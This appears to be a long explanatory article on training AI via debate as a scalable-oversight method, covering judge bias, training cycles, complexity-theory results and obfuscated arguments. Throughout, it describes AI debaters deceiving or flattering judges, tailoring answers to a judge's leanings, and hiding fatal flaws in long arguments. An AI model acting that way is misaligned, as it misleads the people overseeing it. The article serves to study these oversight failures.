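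They call this reflective equilibrium, a term from philosophy for the state people reach by adjusting their beliefs and principles until these fit together. Someone might believe that employers should hire purely on experience but feel that rejecting Eve would be unfair. On reflection, that person would have to revise the principle or give up the feeling.

Nobody can think forever, so training needs a substitute for unlimited reflection. One step is to replace the question "Do you prefer A or B?" with "Do you prefer A or B in light of argument S?" The answer then depends on who picks the argument. Debate gives that choice to two opponents, so if one leaves out something important, the other gains by supplying it. Irving described debate to the Future of Life Institute as both a practical definition of long reflection and an algorithm that can train a model towards it. If both opponents play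 optimally, a short transcript would stand in for everything a patient person would have considered.

It is less certain that people have a reflective equilibrium for debate to approximate. Irving and Askell cite Sugden's warning against picturing a person as a perfectly rational being inside an error-prone psychological shell. Moral judgements come from many parts of the brain, and reasoning has only a limited role in them. If the order in which people hear arguments permanently changes their conclusions, they have several equilibria, and debate has no single target. Irving and Askell reply that a debate can go ahead even if the judge relies on intuition and emotion. It can, but that doesn't establish what the verdicts measure. Irving has also said he would distrust a reflective equilibrium in which people decided to lock in their present values because those values are great.

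### Knowing what judges like, and liking it too

A debater that wins often might have learned what judges approve of, and so predict that this judge will sympathise with carers. It might instead have a habit of giving answers that survive criticism, and recommend Eve only when an opponent would find no serious objection. Or it might hold human values itself, and treat Eve fairly even when no judge will find out.

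The reward directly selects only for the habit of giving answers and statements that win against the current opponent in front of the current judge. A model of what judges approve of helps a debater win, so training favours it indirectly. Sharing the judges' values earns no extra reward. Suppose one debater cares about fairness and another cares only about winning but knows that judges care about fairness. If they write the same statements, they get the same rewards, so training does not favour either one.

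Proponents of debate accept that training may not produce the intended aims. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl et al., 2025) says only that systems could acquire traits such as honesty if the debate rewards them. Irving said in 2019 that a debater's goal is to win, which might not be exactly aligned with what people want. He hoped researchers would find ways to read a debater's motives from its internal workings, so that an opponent could cite them as evidence. A safety argument therefore has to address separately whether training produces the intended aims.

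Even the habit is only as good as the opponent and the judge. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving said that a Go program trained against an opponent of fixed strength learns tricks that beat that opponent, then loses badly to a strong player. He said his own game suffered in the same way when he played too many weak opponents. He expects any fixed reward to have this effect, and the frozen reward model in the Atari experiment did. A debater trained for too long against one unchanging judge could learn to give answers that survive only that judge's criticism.

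Language models already use what they know about a judge. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four models debate 145 moral and opinion questions. They first established which side each model took when asked repeatedly and in different words. Then they described to the model a judge who leaned the other way and let it choose a side to defend. The models tended to choose the judge's side over their own. The actual judge was a weaker model instructed to be objective, so the description alone changed what the debaters chose to argue. These models had no debate training, and training that rewards favorable verdicts would give them more reason to do this.

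### Belief bias

The judge's existing opinions may be too strong for any argument to shift. People tend to rate arguments by whether they already agree with the conclusion rather than by the logic, which psychologists call belief bias. Suppose the judge thinks people with career gaps lack commitment, and Bob opens with this claim. Alice's best reply may rest on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. Since the debate follows only one line of argument, she may never get to defend that premise.

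Irving and colleagues reply that judges don't have to be perfect. By analogy with complexity theory, they expect a threshold of judging ability above which only the debaters' abilities limit the results. Irving and Askell compare debate to an amplifier. Debate will make verdicts less biased if the judge is willing to correct a bias once someone exposes it, but a judge who likes hearing the bias confirmed will train debaters to confirm it, and the results will be worse than with no debate. Irving and Askell call the threshold an intuition, and note that it could vary so much between questions that even good judges fall short on many of them.

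Two experiments give some grounds for hope on questions of fact. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that debates raised people's accuracy from 41% to 58% on unfamiliar science and technology, when about half of them had started with a false belief about the topic. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025) also found that debate helped more than one-sided advice, but it most helped people who already held mainstream beliefs. Moral views are also harder to change than beliefs about supersonic aircraft. To test whether debate improves moral judgments, Irving and colleagues proposed picking a subject on which people's unaided answers show a known bias and measuring whether the bias shrinks as debates get longer.

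If ordinary judges turn out to be too biased, developers can change the judges or the conditions. Irving and colleagues list several findings from psychology that might help:

- Instructions that focus people on what is known, rather than on what they believe, can raise scores on science tests.
- Time pressure increased belief bias in some studies but not in another.
- Tests of cognitive ability and open-mindedness partly predict who is prone to the bias.
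- People who can think of alternative versions of a premise tend to show less of it.

Irving and Askell hope that researchers can find or train "superjudges", and their main model for this is forecasting. Tetlock's Good Judgment Project found amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and kept doing so for years. These amateurs improved further with practice and teamwork. Among forecasters in general, brief training in probability still helped one to two years later.

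Events eventually show whether a forecast was right, but they don't settle questions of value. Researchers could select judges by their accuracy on factual debates with known answers, but they would have to assume that the skill carries over to moral debates. Selection may also change whose values the system learns. If people who pass a reasoning test also tend to be richer or younger, the system will learn their views on career gaps rather than those of the wider population. Irving and Askell warn that any such filter needs careful scrutiny for this kind of bias.

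### Is training to convince also training to deceive?

Irving and colleagues admit that training a very capable AI to be convincing sounds dangerous, since false arguments can also convince people. A debater could mislead people without intending to. Irving and Askell point out that a system that learns only from human judgements may have no notion of truth apart from what people approve of. It might learn to put policy arguments in coded racial language because such arguments won more often.

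Part of the reply is that no debater has to defend a falsehood in the original two-answer design. Systems trained without debate can also learn to fool people, as the robot hand did, and debate at least adds an opponent who gains by exposing the deception. Irving and colleagues doubt that one short sentence could manipulate the judge, and the opponent can warn the judge before the next one, so even direct manipulation might be manageable.

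All of this depends on debate's central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. For factual claims, a document or calculation often exposes the lie. Value-laden descriptions are harder to refute. If Bob says that Eve "walked away from her career" and Alice says that she "put her family first", both descriptions fit the dates on the résumé. Alice can point out that Bob's wording is slanted, but the judge has no fact to check and can only go by their reaction to each phrase.

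The 2025 experiment on moral and opinion questions gives mixed support to the claim that sincere arguments have an advantage. The models won more often when they defended the side they had consistently taken beforehand. But when another model compared their arguments in pairs, it rated their arguments against that side higher, especially for clarity and relevance. A judge who rewards polish could therefore cancel out the advantage of sincerity.

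### When judges disagree

Two judges who both reason well may still disagree about Eve. Irving and Askell expect some disagreements between people and between cultures to persist even at reflective equilibrium. Unless it is adjusted, the reward favors the majority's answer. Suppose that 70% of judges would side with interviewing Eve and 30% against, however well the debaters argue. A debater can then expect a reward of 0.7 for answering yes and 0.3 for answering no. Its best strategy is to answer yes every time, so the minority's view disappears from the system's answers. If the debater can tell who is judging, it can earn a higher reward by giving each judge the answer that judge prefers.

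Irving and Askell want a system to recognise such disagreements instead. It could then look for an action that is reasonable on either view, such as a ten-minute phone call with Eve, or leave the matter for people to discuss further. This requires judges to let a debater win by showing that the question is still open. Irving and Askell regard inaction as a fallback that is usually safe, though they acknowledge exceptions. For example, a driver whose brakes have failed must swerve left or right at once. Irving told the Future of Life Institute that he assumes humanity's largest moral choices can wait, and he called this a very strong assumption.

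Developers could also have several judges vote on each debate, but their combined verdicts can be inconsistent even when each judge is consistent. Suppose that three judges would each interview Eve only if she is qualified and there is time for another interview.

| | Is Eve qualified? | Is there time? | Interview her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
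| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A system trained on these majorities would learn that Eve meets both conditions and that nobody should interview her. The alternative is to let each judge reflect fully on the whole question and then count the votes. Irving worries about that too, because long reflection could lead some individuals to disastrous conclusions. He expects a mixture of the two to be necessary, but said he didn't know what it should be.

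### Errors that all judges share

Voting is better at removing individual mistakes. If seven judges make independent errors, their majority is right 71% of the time when each judge is right 60% of the time, but only 29% of the time when each is right 40% of the time. In the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, majority votes among people who had read a debate reached 62.5% accuracy and votes weighted by confidence reached 65.3%, while discussing the debate as a group did not improve accuracy.

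If all the judges make the same mistake, adding more of them doesn't help. Judge models are especially prone to this. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 on one benchmark for juries made from a single model, Qwen3 (0 would mean unrelated errors). Mixing models from different families did not make the errors independent. People differ more from one another, but *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists several reasons they could all make the same mistake, including cognitive biases and moral blind spots.

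Better debaters cannot fix an error that people share either. In a comment on GreaterWrong, Irving describes debate as a shortcut through a huge computation in which people would answer every small question on every branch of an argument. If their answers share a bias, the full computation can give a dangerous result, and a debate that imitates it perfectly will have the same problem. He gives the example of AI companies that plan to use such methods to supervise automated safety research. People love to be optimistic about new safety schemes, so they may approve one that doesn't work.

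Irving's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) proposes a partial defence. It assumes that people's answers are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, without assuming that anyone knows which ones. Alice argues for a claim and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may choose a set of questions on which he can replace the human answer with anything he likes, provided that the set is small enough:

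Pr(Bob overrules the answer to x) ≤ ε, for a question x drawn from the distribution μ

Suppose μ covers 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob may overrule ten answers. If Alice's case depends on a single human judgement, Bob overrules it and wins. If her conclusion follows from any majority of 25 separate judgements, he would have to overrule 13 of them, which exceeds his limit, so she wins. With debaters of unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that still holds if the answers to any fraction ε of the questions are wrong.

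The choice of μ matters because people may be reliable on the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer the argument towards strange questions that people nearly always get wrong. Those questions might make up far less than 1% of ordinary ones and still decide most debates. Developers can read the debates to find out which questions come up, but they still have to assume that people answer most of those correctly.

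Bob also cannot list every answer he would overrule. Irving suggested saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the argument begins. Whenever a human answer matters, the protocol asks Cliff whether to overrule it, and resets him afterward so that he can't adapt his choices to the debate. Testing Cliff on random questions from μ shows whether he stays within the limit. However, Cliff has to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving was not sure how to avoid this.

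A commenter raised a more basic difficulty. The answers that bear on a particular question may be such a tiny fraction of all possible answers that Bob can overrule every one. A moral blind spot could also affect only a tiny fraction of answers. If people are prejudiced against one small group of applicants, Bob can overrule every human judgement about that group. Alice then can't win with the prejudiced answer, but she can't win with the right one either unless she can argue for it from judgements about other people.

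It is also unclear how to set ε. The discussion below the post suggests checking a sample of answers against those of larger teams with more expertise and time. It also suggests raising ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lowering it a little, but this bases the limit on usefulness rather than safety. For questions of value, a larger team may share the blind spot, and counting errors requires a right answer to compare with. If that answer is what people would say at reflective equilibrium, nobody can look it up, and estimates of ε will depend on how well the checking process approximates it.

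## Theory: what the verdict rewards under perfect play

The case for debate training rests on the claim that it is harder to lie in a debate than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues call this their central claim and say that only experiments can show whether it holds in a given setting. If it does, they hope that under optimal play both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can and look for anything the other has missed. They also hope that self-play will reach strategies close to this and stay near them, and that the trained systems will be about as capable as systems trained without safety measures.

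Debate training could produce a less capable model if arguing well takes up capacity the model could otherwise use to know more answers. Human verdicts also arrive much more slowly than results from a simulated environment. Either problem would tempt developers to use a less safe method. Irving and colleagues reply that looking for objections to one's own answer is a good way to think, so a strong model might do it even without debate training. They add that people may not want to act on answers that nobody can explain to them.

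Theorists have mostly studied whether honest answers win under optimal play. More recent work has examined whether training reaches such play, with mixed results.

### From P to PSPACE

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the work of solving them grows with the length of the question. A problem is in the class P if a fast algorithm can solve it, where "fast" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of that length, such as its square or cube. For a problem in NP, a fast algorithm can at least check a "yes" answer if given the right evidence. For example, finding out whether 8,051 has a factor between 2 and 90 takes some searching, but anyone who is told 83 can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051.

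PSPACE limits memory instead of time. An algorithm may run for longer than the age of the universe, provided its memory use grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. For example, an algorithm can find perfect play in Go with a limited number of turns by trying every possible game one after another, and it only has to store the current game.

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a fast algorithm H that outputs 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Alice argues for yes and Bob for no. If only Alice speaks, she can win exactly when some statement x makes H output 1, as in NP. If Bob can reply with y, she needs an x for which H outputs 1 whatever y he chooses. The holiday question has this form, since the best destination is one that no other destination beats. In the table, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every", and each turn adds one of these symbols.

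| Turns | The answer is yes if | Class | Comparable way to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) = 1 | P | Imitating people's answers |
| 1 | ∃x: H(q, x) = 1 | NP | Rewarding outputs that people approve of |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1 | Σ₂P | Two-turn debate |
| n | ∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ …: H(q, x₁, …, xₙ) = 1 | ΣₙP | Debate with n turns |
| Growing as a power of the question's length | The same, with more turns | PSPACE | Debate of variable length |

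The theorem states that every problem in PSPACE has a fast judge under which optimal play gives the right answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that complexity theorists had studied much the same contest in 1981. The new idea in 2018 was to use it for training AI.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) showed in *Debate is efficient with your time* that the judge needs to read very little of such a debate. Alice writes out every step of the check that the judge would otherwise perform, Bob points to a step that doesn't follow, and the judge looks only at that step. If the check has m steps, the judge reads at most log₂ m + 3 bits, or 23 bits for a check of about a million steps. The extra three bits are the result of the disputed step and its two inputs.

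### Counting primes by debate

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the problem of counting primes. There are 25 primes up to 100, but suppose Alice claims 26. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and since her two counts must add up to 26, at least one of them is wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, Alice splits it again, and they continue until a single number is left.

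| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits it | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 25 | 15 in 1–50, 11 in 51–100 | 51–100 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 10 | 6 in 51–75, 5 in 76–100 | 76–100 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 4 | 2 in 76–88, 3 in 89–100 | 89–100 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 2 | 2 in 89–94, 1 in 95–100 | 89–94 |
| 89–94 | 2 | 1 | 2 in 89–91, 0 in 92–94 | 89–91 |
| 89–91 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 89–90, 1 in 91 | 91 |

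Alice is now committed to the claim that 91 is prime. The judge finds that 91 = 7 × 13, and Alice loses. The judge has done six additions and tested one number, without learning how many primes there are. Nobody could list all the primes of up to 100 digits, but a debate about how many there are would take only about 330 halvings.

If Alice says 25 and splits the range honestly, Bob has no false count to attack. If she says 26, the lie fails only because Bob always knows which half contains the false count. If he disputed the wrong half even once, she could tell the truth from then on and win with a false total.

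The same method can check a long simulation, with Alice stating the result at the halfway point each time. It fails if the simulation involves chance, because Alice could choose the random events so that every step looks plausible but the overall outcome is extremely unlikely. Irving and colleagues left this problem open.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which in general takes unlimited computing power. It also assumes a judge that never makes a mistake, and it lets one choose a different judging algorithm H for each problem, which nobody can do with human judges. Irving and colleagues therefore present the result as an analogy. They don't expect trained models to solve everything in PSPACE, and conclude only that human supervision need not be what limits the models.

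Human judges may struggle with steps that an algorithm would handle mechanically. A debate about a proof of several thousand pages might come down to one line. Both debaters accept that the free functor is the left adjoint of the forgetful functor, that there is only one forgetful functor, and that left adjoints are unique, but Alice denies that there is only one free functor. A judge who has never heard of functors can still see that she must be wrong. But Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about relying on this, since a debater might slip in a statement that only looks logical. Some judgements also depend on methods the judge hasn't learned, such as combining probabilities, and a debater may be unable to convince the judge that the method is sound.

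In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object to the analogy because it treats an AI system's advantage over people as a matter of computing power. They think a system that seems to solve intractable problems has more likely learned something about the cases that occur in the world. The theorem also assumes the debaters know the judge's rule, whereas in training they have to discover what the judge accepts.

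### When a fixed number of turns is enough

Kovařík and Carey studied debates in which each side can make only N statements. In their main model, a world w is a long list of features with values between 0 and 1, and the question asks for some function f of these features. Both debaters know the whole list. They state answers a₁ and a₂, then take turns revealing one feature at a time. They can't gain by lying about a feature because the opponent can point out the lie and the judge can check it. The judge starts with accurate probabilities for what worlds are like, updates them on each revealed feature, and ends with an estimate f̂. The first debater receives

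|f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|

and the second receives the negative of this, so the answer closer to the judge's estimate wins. The error of the debate is the distance between the winning answer and the truth.

In an invented example of the model, a bridge is safe only if all its bolts are sound. As far as the judge knows, each bolt has an even chance of being sound, but in fact they all are. Alice answers 1, for safe, and Bob answers 0. Each can reveal three features.

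If the bridge has three bolts, Alice reveals all of them. The judge's estimate rises to 1, and Bob can't lower it. Kovařík and Carey prove that the true answer always wins when it depends on at most N features, because either debater can reveal them all without help.

Suppose all ten bolts in a bridge are sound, but Alice can show the judge only three, while Bob talks about the paint. The judge gives each unseen bolt an independent ½ chance of being sound, so the chance that all seven are sound is (½)⁷, or 0.8%. Bob therefore wins by falsely claiming that a bolt is loose, without any evidence. A debater who foresaw this would do best to open with a 0.8% chance that all the bolts are sound, which is almost as wrong as Bob's answer.

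Two other kinds of question cause trouble. In the first, every fact can reverse the conclusion, as when the answer depends on whether the number of true features is odd. The judge may stay at 50% until the last fact, or swing confidently from one side to the other with each statement. Irving and colleagues suggest checking for these swings by asking judges for their opinion several times during a debate. The second kind lets a debater stall by raising unlikely problems that have equally unlikely solutions. The opponent must use a turn to explain each solution, so an honest debater who faces enough of these problems runs out of turns.

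Kovařík and Carey's debaters can reveal facts but can't make general claims, which is why they fail on the ten bolts even though Bob could handle the primes up to 100. In an ordinary debate, Alice could claim that all ten bolts are sound, and Bob would have to name a loose one. Kovařík and Carey consider such claims critical to the success of debate, because a debater who makes one is committed to something the opponent can attack.

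Their model is also useful for questions where people weigh independent pros and cons. Suppose each point of strength doubles the odds in favour of one side. The case for interviewing Eve has four arguments with strengths 3, 2, 2 and 2, and the case against her has two with strengths 4 and 3. With two statements each, the strongest arguments for her total 5 and those against her total 7, so a judge who began at even odds gives her a 20% chance of being the right choice. With four statements each, the totals are 9 and 7, and her chance rises to 80%. A short debate therefore favours the side with a few strong arguments over the side with many moderate ones. If debaters present their strongest arguments first, the judge can stop as soon as the losing side's remaining arguments could no longer change the result.

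Kovařík and Carey also propose a check that developers could run without knowing the right answer. Developers would hold the debate in both orders and compare the judge's final estimates. If the estimates differ by δ, the debate's worst-case error is at least δ/2. A small difference doesn't show that the error is small. With ten bolts, both orders give an estimate of 0.8%, which is almost completely wrong.

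### Play that is only nearly optimal

Trained debaters will never play perfectly, so it matters whether nearly optimal play is also nearly honest. Irving and colleagues hope that debaters near the optimum would sometimes miss arguments but not try to mislead, and admit that this is far from a solid argument. The prime-counting example shows how this could fail. If Bob picks the right half 99% of the time, he catches the lie about the primes up to 100 in 94% of debates, but he would catch a lie that takes 330 halvings to expose in less than 4%.

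Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that nearly optimal play is good enough in their protocol, where one debater estimates how likely various claims are to be true. They assume that the debaters can answer the claims that come up, and that small errors in these claims can't easily overturn the conclusion. They measure this sensitivity by a number ρ, which is 4, for example, when the conclusion depends on what most studies found and two thirds of them agree. With ρ = 4 and three levels of claims, the proof guarantees more than 90% right answers only if each debater's payoff is within about 0.00008 of the best it could get, on a scale from −1 to 1. Training is unlikely to come that close, and a few thousand verdicts would be too few to tell whether it had.

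The usual measure of distance from optimal play is exploitability. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as the average amount a player could gain by switching to their best reply while the others keep their strategies. In large games, researchers can only estimate it. *NashPG* (2025) does so by training a new opponent against each finished policy and measuring how much that opponent wins. This gives a lower bound, since the opponent may have missed the best reply. Developers could test a debater in the same way, but failing to find a winning lie wouldn't prove that none exists.

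### Training that goes in circles

Irving and colleagues describe one way training might never settle. Both debaters become honest and learn to expose lies. Once nobody lies, they lose the ability to expose lies. Then one starts lying again and wins for a while.

In a small invented game with this pattern, Bob can either look for lies or work on his own case. The table shows Alice's chance of winning.

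| | Bob looks for lies | Bob argues his own case |
|---|---|---|
| Alice is honest | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Alice lies | 0.1 | 0.9 |

When Bob argues his own case, Alice does better by lying. Bob then does better by looking for lies, so Alice does better by being honest, and once she is honest, Bob does better by arguing his own case again. At optimal play, Alice lies in 20% of debates and Bob looks for lies in 40%. Always being honest is therefore not optimal for Alice in this game, because Bob is at a disadvantage if he looks for lies when she is honest. For the central claim to hold, such disadvantages would have to be absent or at least small.

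Standard learning methods don't settle at the optimum of such a game. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017) proves that a broad family of them keeps returning close to its starting point when optimal play mixes all the available strategies. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) extends such results to many games with more complicated payoffs. It also notes that practical algorithms, which all learn in discrete steps, can drift steadily away from the optimum. Modifications such as adding negative momentum to the updates make learning more stable.

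Training against a pool of opponents from earlier stages can also break a cycle, because some of them will still lie. The first version of AlphaGo used such a pool, but later versions did not. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the critic several times for each update of the debater who proposes answers, so that the proposer always faces something close to the best reply.

A more thorough solution would make honesty the best strategy whatever the opponent does. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) designed a protocol with this property for problems that debaters can break into claims without making the conclusion too sensitive to errors. They say that training towards such a strategy is much more stable than training towards one that depends on the opponent. Their guarantee also covers each individual question, whereas Brown-Cohen and colleagues guaranteed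 right answers only on average. Bob could still forget how to expose lies, because he loses to an honest Alice whatever he does, so his reward gives him no reason to keep that skill.

### Convergence in very large games

Even when play cycles, its average over time can approach the optimum. In the game above, Alice might lie constantly in some periods and never in others, but still lie in 20% of debates overall. *The Hidden Game Problem* (Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan, 2025) recounts the general result that if both players in a zero-sum game keep their average regret close to zero, their average play approaches a Nash equilibrium. A player's regret is the extra reward the best single strategy would have earned in hindsight.

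Developers usually release the final model, though, and that model could come from a period of lying. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) cites algorithms whose final policy also converges when two language models have opposed payoffs. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* cites proofs that policy gradient methods, which include REINFORCE, get close to a Nash equilibrium if they have a suitable regularising term. The time they need grows as a power of the number of states in the game. In a debate, every possible transcript is a state. A debater who writes 400 words from a vocabulary of 1,000 already has 10¹²⁰⁰ options, so this guarantee is of no practical use.

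Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, looked for methods that can handle so many options. They assume that the debater has an oracle, meaning a procedure that instantly finds the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far. Earlier work had shown that this is not enough, since the regret of any efficient method can still grow with the square root of the number of options N. If the oracle adds random noise to the payoffs before choosing, total regret over T rounds grows only as

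√(T ln N)

With 10¹²⁰⁰ options, reducing the average regret to 0.05 would take about a million rounds, ignoring constant factors. That is roughly 100 times the number of verdicts Arnesen and colleagues used in one training iteration. Without the noise, a debater would always give the reply that looks best so far, and an opponent could anticipate it.

Chen and colleagues also had the long-outdated GPT-3.5 debate 100 reading comprehension questions under several conditions. The judge chose the right answer more often when the debaters varied their wording at random and saw slightly noisy scores. The researchers didn't train the debaters, so the experiment doesn't test convergence.

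Buzaglo and colleagues assume that only r of the N options are worth considering, for instance because most strings of words are ungrammatical or irrelevant. Their algorithm finds these options as it plays, and its computing time per round does not depend on N. A language model's initial training on text might rule out many of the other options in advance. All these results still depend on finding the best reply, which is the hard part of a debate.

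### Learning what the judge accepts

Lechner and colleagues removed the assumption that the debaters know the judge's rule. Their debaters know only a set of rules the judge might be using, and learn more from each verdict. The judge never reveals the right answers. A mistake is a round in which Alice proposes a wrong answer, whoever wins.

In one example, Alice faces a single question with two possible answers and can choose between two arguments. One argument settles the matter, while the other makes the verdict depend on Bob's reply. If Alice begins at random, she has a one in four chance of combining the wrong answer with the inconclusive argument. If Bob then keeps giving the reply that helps her, she wins every round and has no reason to change. Judged by worst-case losses, Bob is doing as well as possible, because a perfect Alice would always beat him. If he instead minimises the losses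 he could have avoided, he gives the other reply, and Alice makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average however long they play. Reinforcement learning rewards Bob for each win, so it should correct his habit as long as he sometimes tries the other reply.

Lechner and colleagues construct a game in which debaters who minimise avoidable losses can still get half of all answers wrong, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. They suggest that developers try training with cooperation, but they assume that cooperating debaters aim for few mistakes. In training, the reward has to come from verdicts, and sharing it brings back the risk that the debaters agree on a lie.

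Cooperating debaters are also sensitive to the judge's errors. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after each guess, k wrong labels cause about k extra mistakes, plus a smaller term. In debate, Lechner and colleagues prove that k wrong verdicts can cause a number of mistakes proportional to k × d, where d is the number of mistakes the best debaters would make with a perfect judge. If d is 10 and the judge errs in 100 of 10,000 rounds (1%), the debaters could give on the order of 1,000 wrong answers (10%).

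## Theory: flaws that neither debater can locate

Bob always knows where the lie is in the debate about counting primes, but real opponents often don't. Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and their colleagues at OpenAI ran debates between people in 2019 and 2020, and found that a dishonest debater can often build what they called an obfuscated argument, which has a fatal flaw that neither side can locate.

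### Debates about physics

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates from 2019 in which human debaters stood in for AI systems that know more than their judge. The debates used puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*, such as whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. They chose such a high target because they wanted honesty to have a clear, systematic advantage, and because they could measure this faster than a small improvement over unaided judges.

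At first, the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text. The results were unreliable even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on a debate and could question the debaters. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or repeated their most persuasive point in new words. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of a melting iceberg varied. The opponent asked what "varying" meant and added their own question.

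The team therefore made the debates recursive. Each debater supported an answer with two to four short claims, the opponent objected to some of them, and the next round dealt with one disputed objection. Whoever won the last round won the debate. This made it harder to change the subject, but debaters could still exploit ambiguous words. One debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases, so water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice that remains, its displacement does increase, but water doesn't have to spill. If it includes the air, an increase in displacement would make water spill, but the displacement doesn't increase. The debater could defend whichever step the opponent attacked by choosing the meaning that made it true.

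Cross-examination was meant to stop debaters from shifting the meaning of a term to suit their argument. The protocol saves a copy of a debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is under attack, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. With a language model, making the copy only requires removing the later messages from the model's input. Human debaters can't be copied, so the rules let an opponent who was surprised by an answer return to the point where the term first came up and try a different line. In theory, cross-examination also extends the class of problems that optimal play can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, which is larger.

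Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (December 2020) lists further fixes. Dishonest debaters made claims that were each true but misleading together, so the new rules let the opponent dispute which answer the claims supported. Some kept the debate from ending by returning to the same question, so the rules also deducted a little from a debater's score for choosing the next topic.

The team also had to change how it rewarded probabilities. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says so while the other says 99.99%. If the prediction closer to the outcome wins, the overconfident debater wins 98% of the time. The team replaced this rule with a logarithmic score. The overconfident debater then scores 0.02 points more than the honest one in 98 cases out of 100, but 5.3 points less in each of the other two.

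### An argument with 1,000 steps

None of these repairs works against an obfuscated argument. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that, as far as anyone can tell, has an even chance of being true. She then makes two claims, that A is true and that A implies F. The first claim is wrong if A is false, and the second is wrong if A is true. She can split each claim in two again with a slightly more elaborate version of the same trick. After ten rounds of splitting, she has 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false. Alice doesn't know which one, so Bob couldn't find out even with full access to her reasoning.

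In an argument of 1,000 steps with a single flaw, both debaters might know that the conclusion is wrong but not which step is flawed. If Bob picks one step for the judge to check, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the flaw. Repeatedly halving the argument doesn't help, because he would have to guess the right half ten times in a row, and (½)¹⁰ is 1 in 1,024. For a 90% chance, he would need the judge to check 900 steps.

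Bob can tell the judge that there must be a flaw somewhere, but he could say the same if Alice's argument were sound and he were the dishonest one. A step the judge checks will always be correct if the argument is sound, and 99.9% of the time if it is flawed. So a judge who started with a 50% estimate that the argument is flawed should lower it only to 49.97% after finding a step correct.

The reward depends on what the judge does with an unproven complaint. If each debate ends with one random check, Alice can expect the following:

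| | Her argument is sound | Her argument has one hidden flaw |
|---|---|---|
| The judge accepts an argument unless Bob can show a flaw | 1 | 0.999 |
| The judge rejects an argument if Bob says it has a flaw somewhere | 0 | 0 |

The OpenAI team used the more lenient rule. Under it, a dishonest debater loses only once in a thousand debates, so training hardly discourages obfuscation. Under the stricter rule, no long argument can win, so debaters can't convey anything that needs one to justify it.

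Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but a dishonest debater can still claim that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The opponent knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to learn something about the factors to say which. In this case the honest debater might win by explaining that factors are hard to find, so a failure to find one means little. Barnes and Christiano therefore don't expect this example to defeat debate.

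Their physics arguments are more worrying because they look like honest ones. The team could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question it was studying. The honest arguments were also long, and many of their steps had to hold at once. One had about 30 claims with less than half of it written out. On the final claim they disagreed about most, one debater put the probability at nearly 100% and the other at 96%. To decide for the honest side, the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim about unfamiliar physics. However, when a reader asked whether other experts could find the flaws, the team had not tested this systematically.

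The results about optimal play don't cover this problem because they assume debaters of unlimited ability, who would find the flaw. One such result is the 2026 proof by Brown-Cohen and colleagues that a judge needs to read only a few bits of a debate. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if a random search would expose it when it is wrong, either because the argument is short or because overturning it would take many flaws. They believed that many important decisions have no such argument. For example, a physicist may know from long experience that an approach to a problem will work but be unable to turn that experience into steps a layperson can check.

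### Doubly-efficient debate

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras made it possible to find the flaw by requiring Alice to write out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge. The judge then checks only the step that Bob disputes. Bob can find a false step among 1,000 by reading them all and predicting how a person would judge each one, which takes computing time but no human time.

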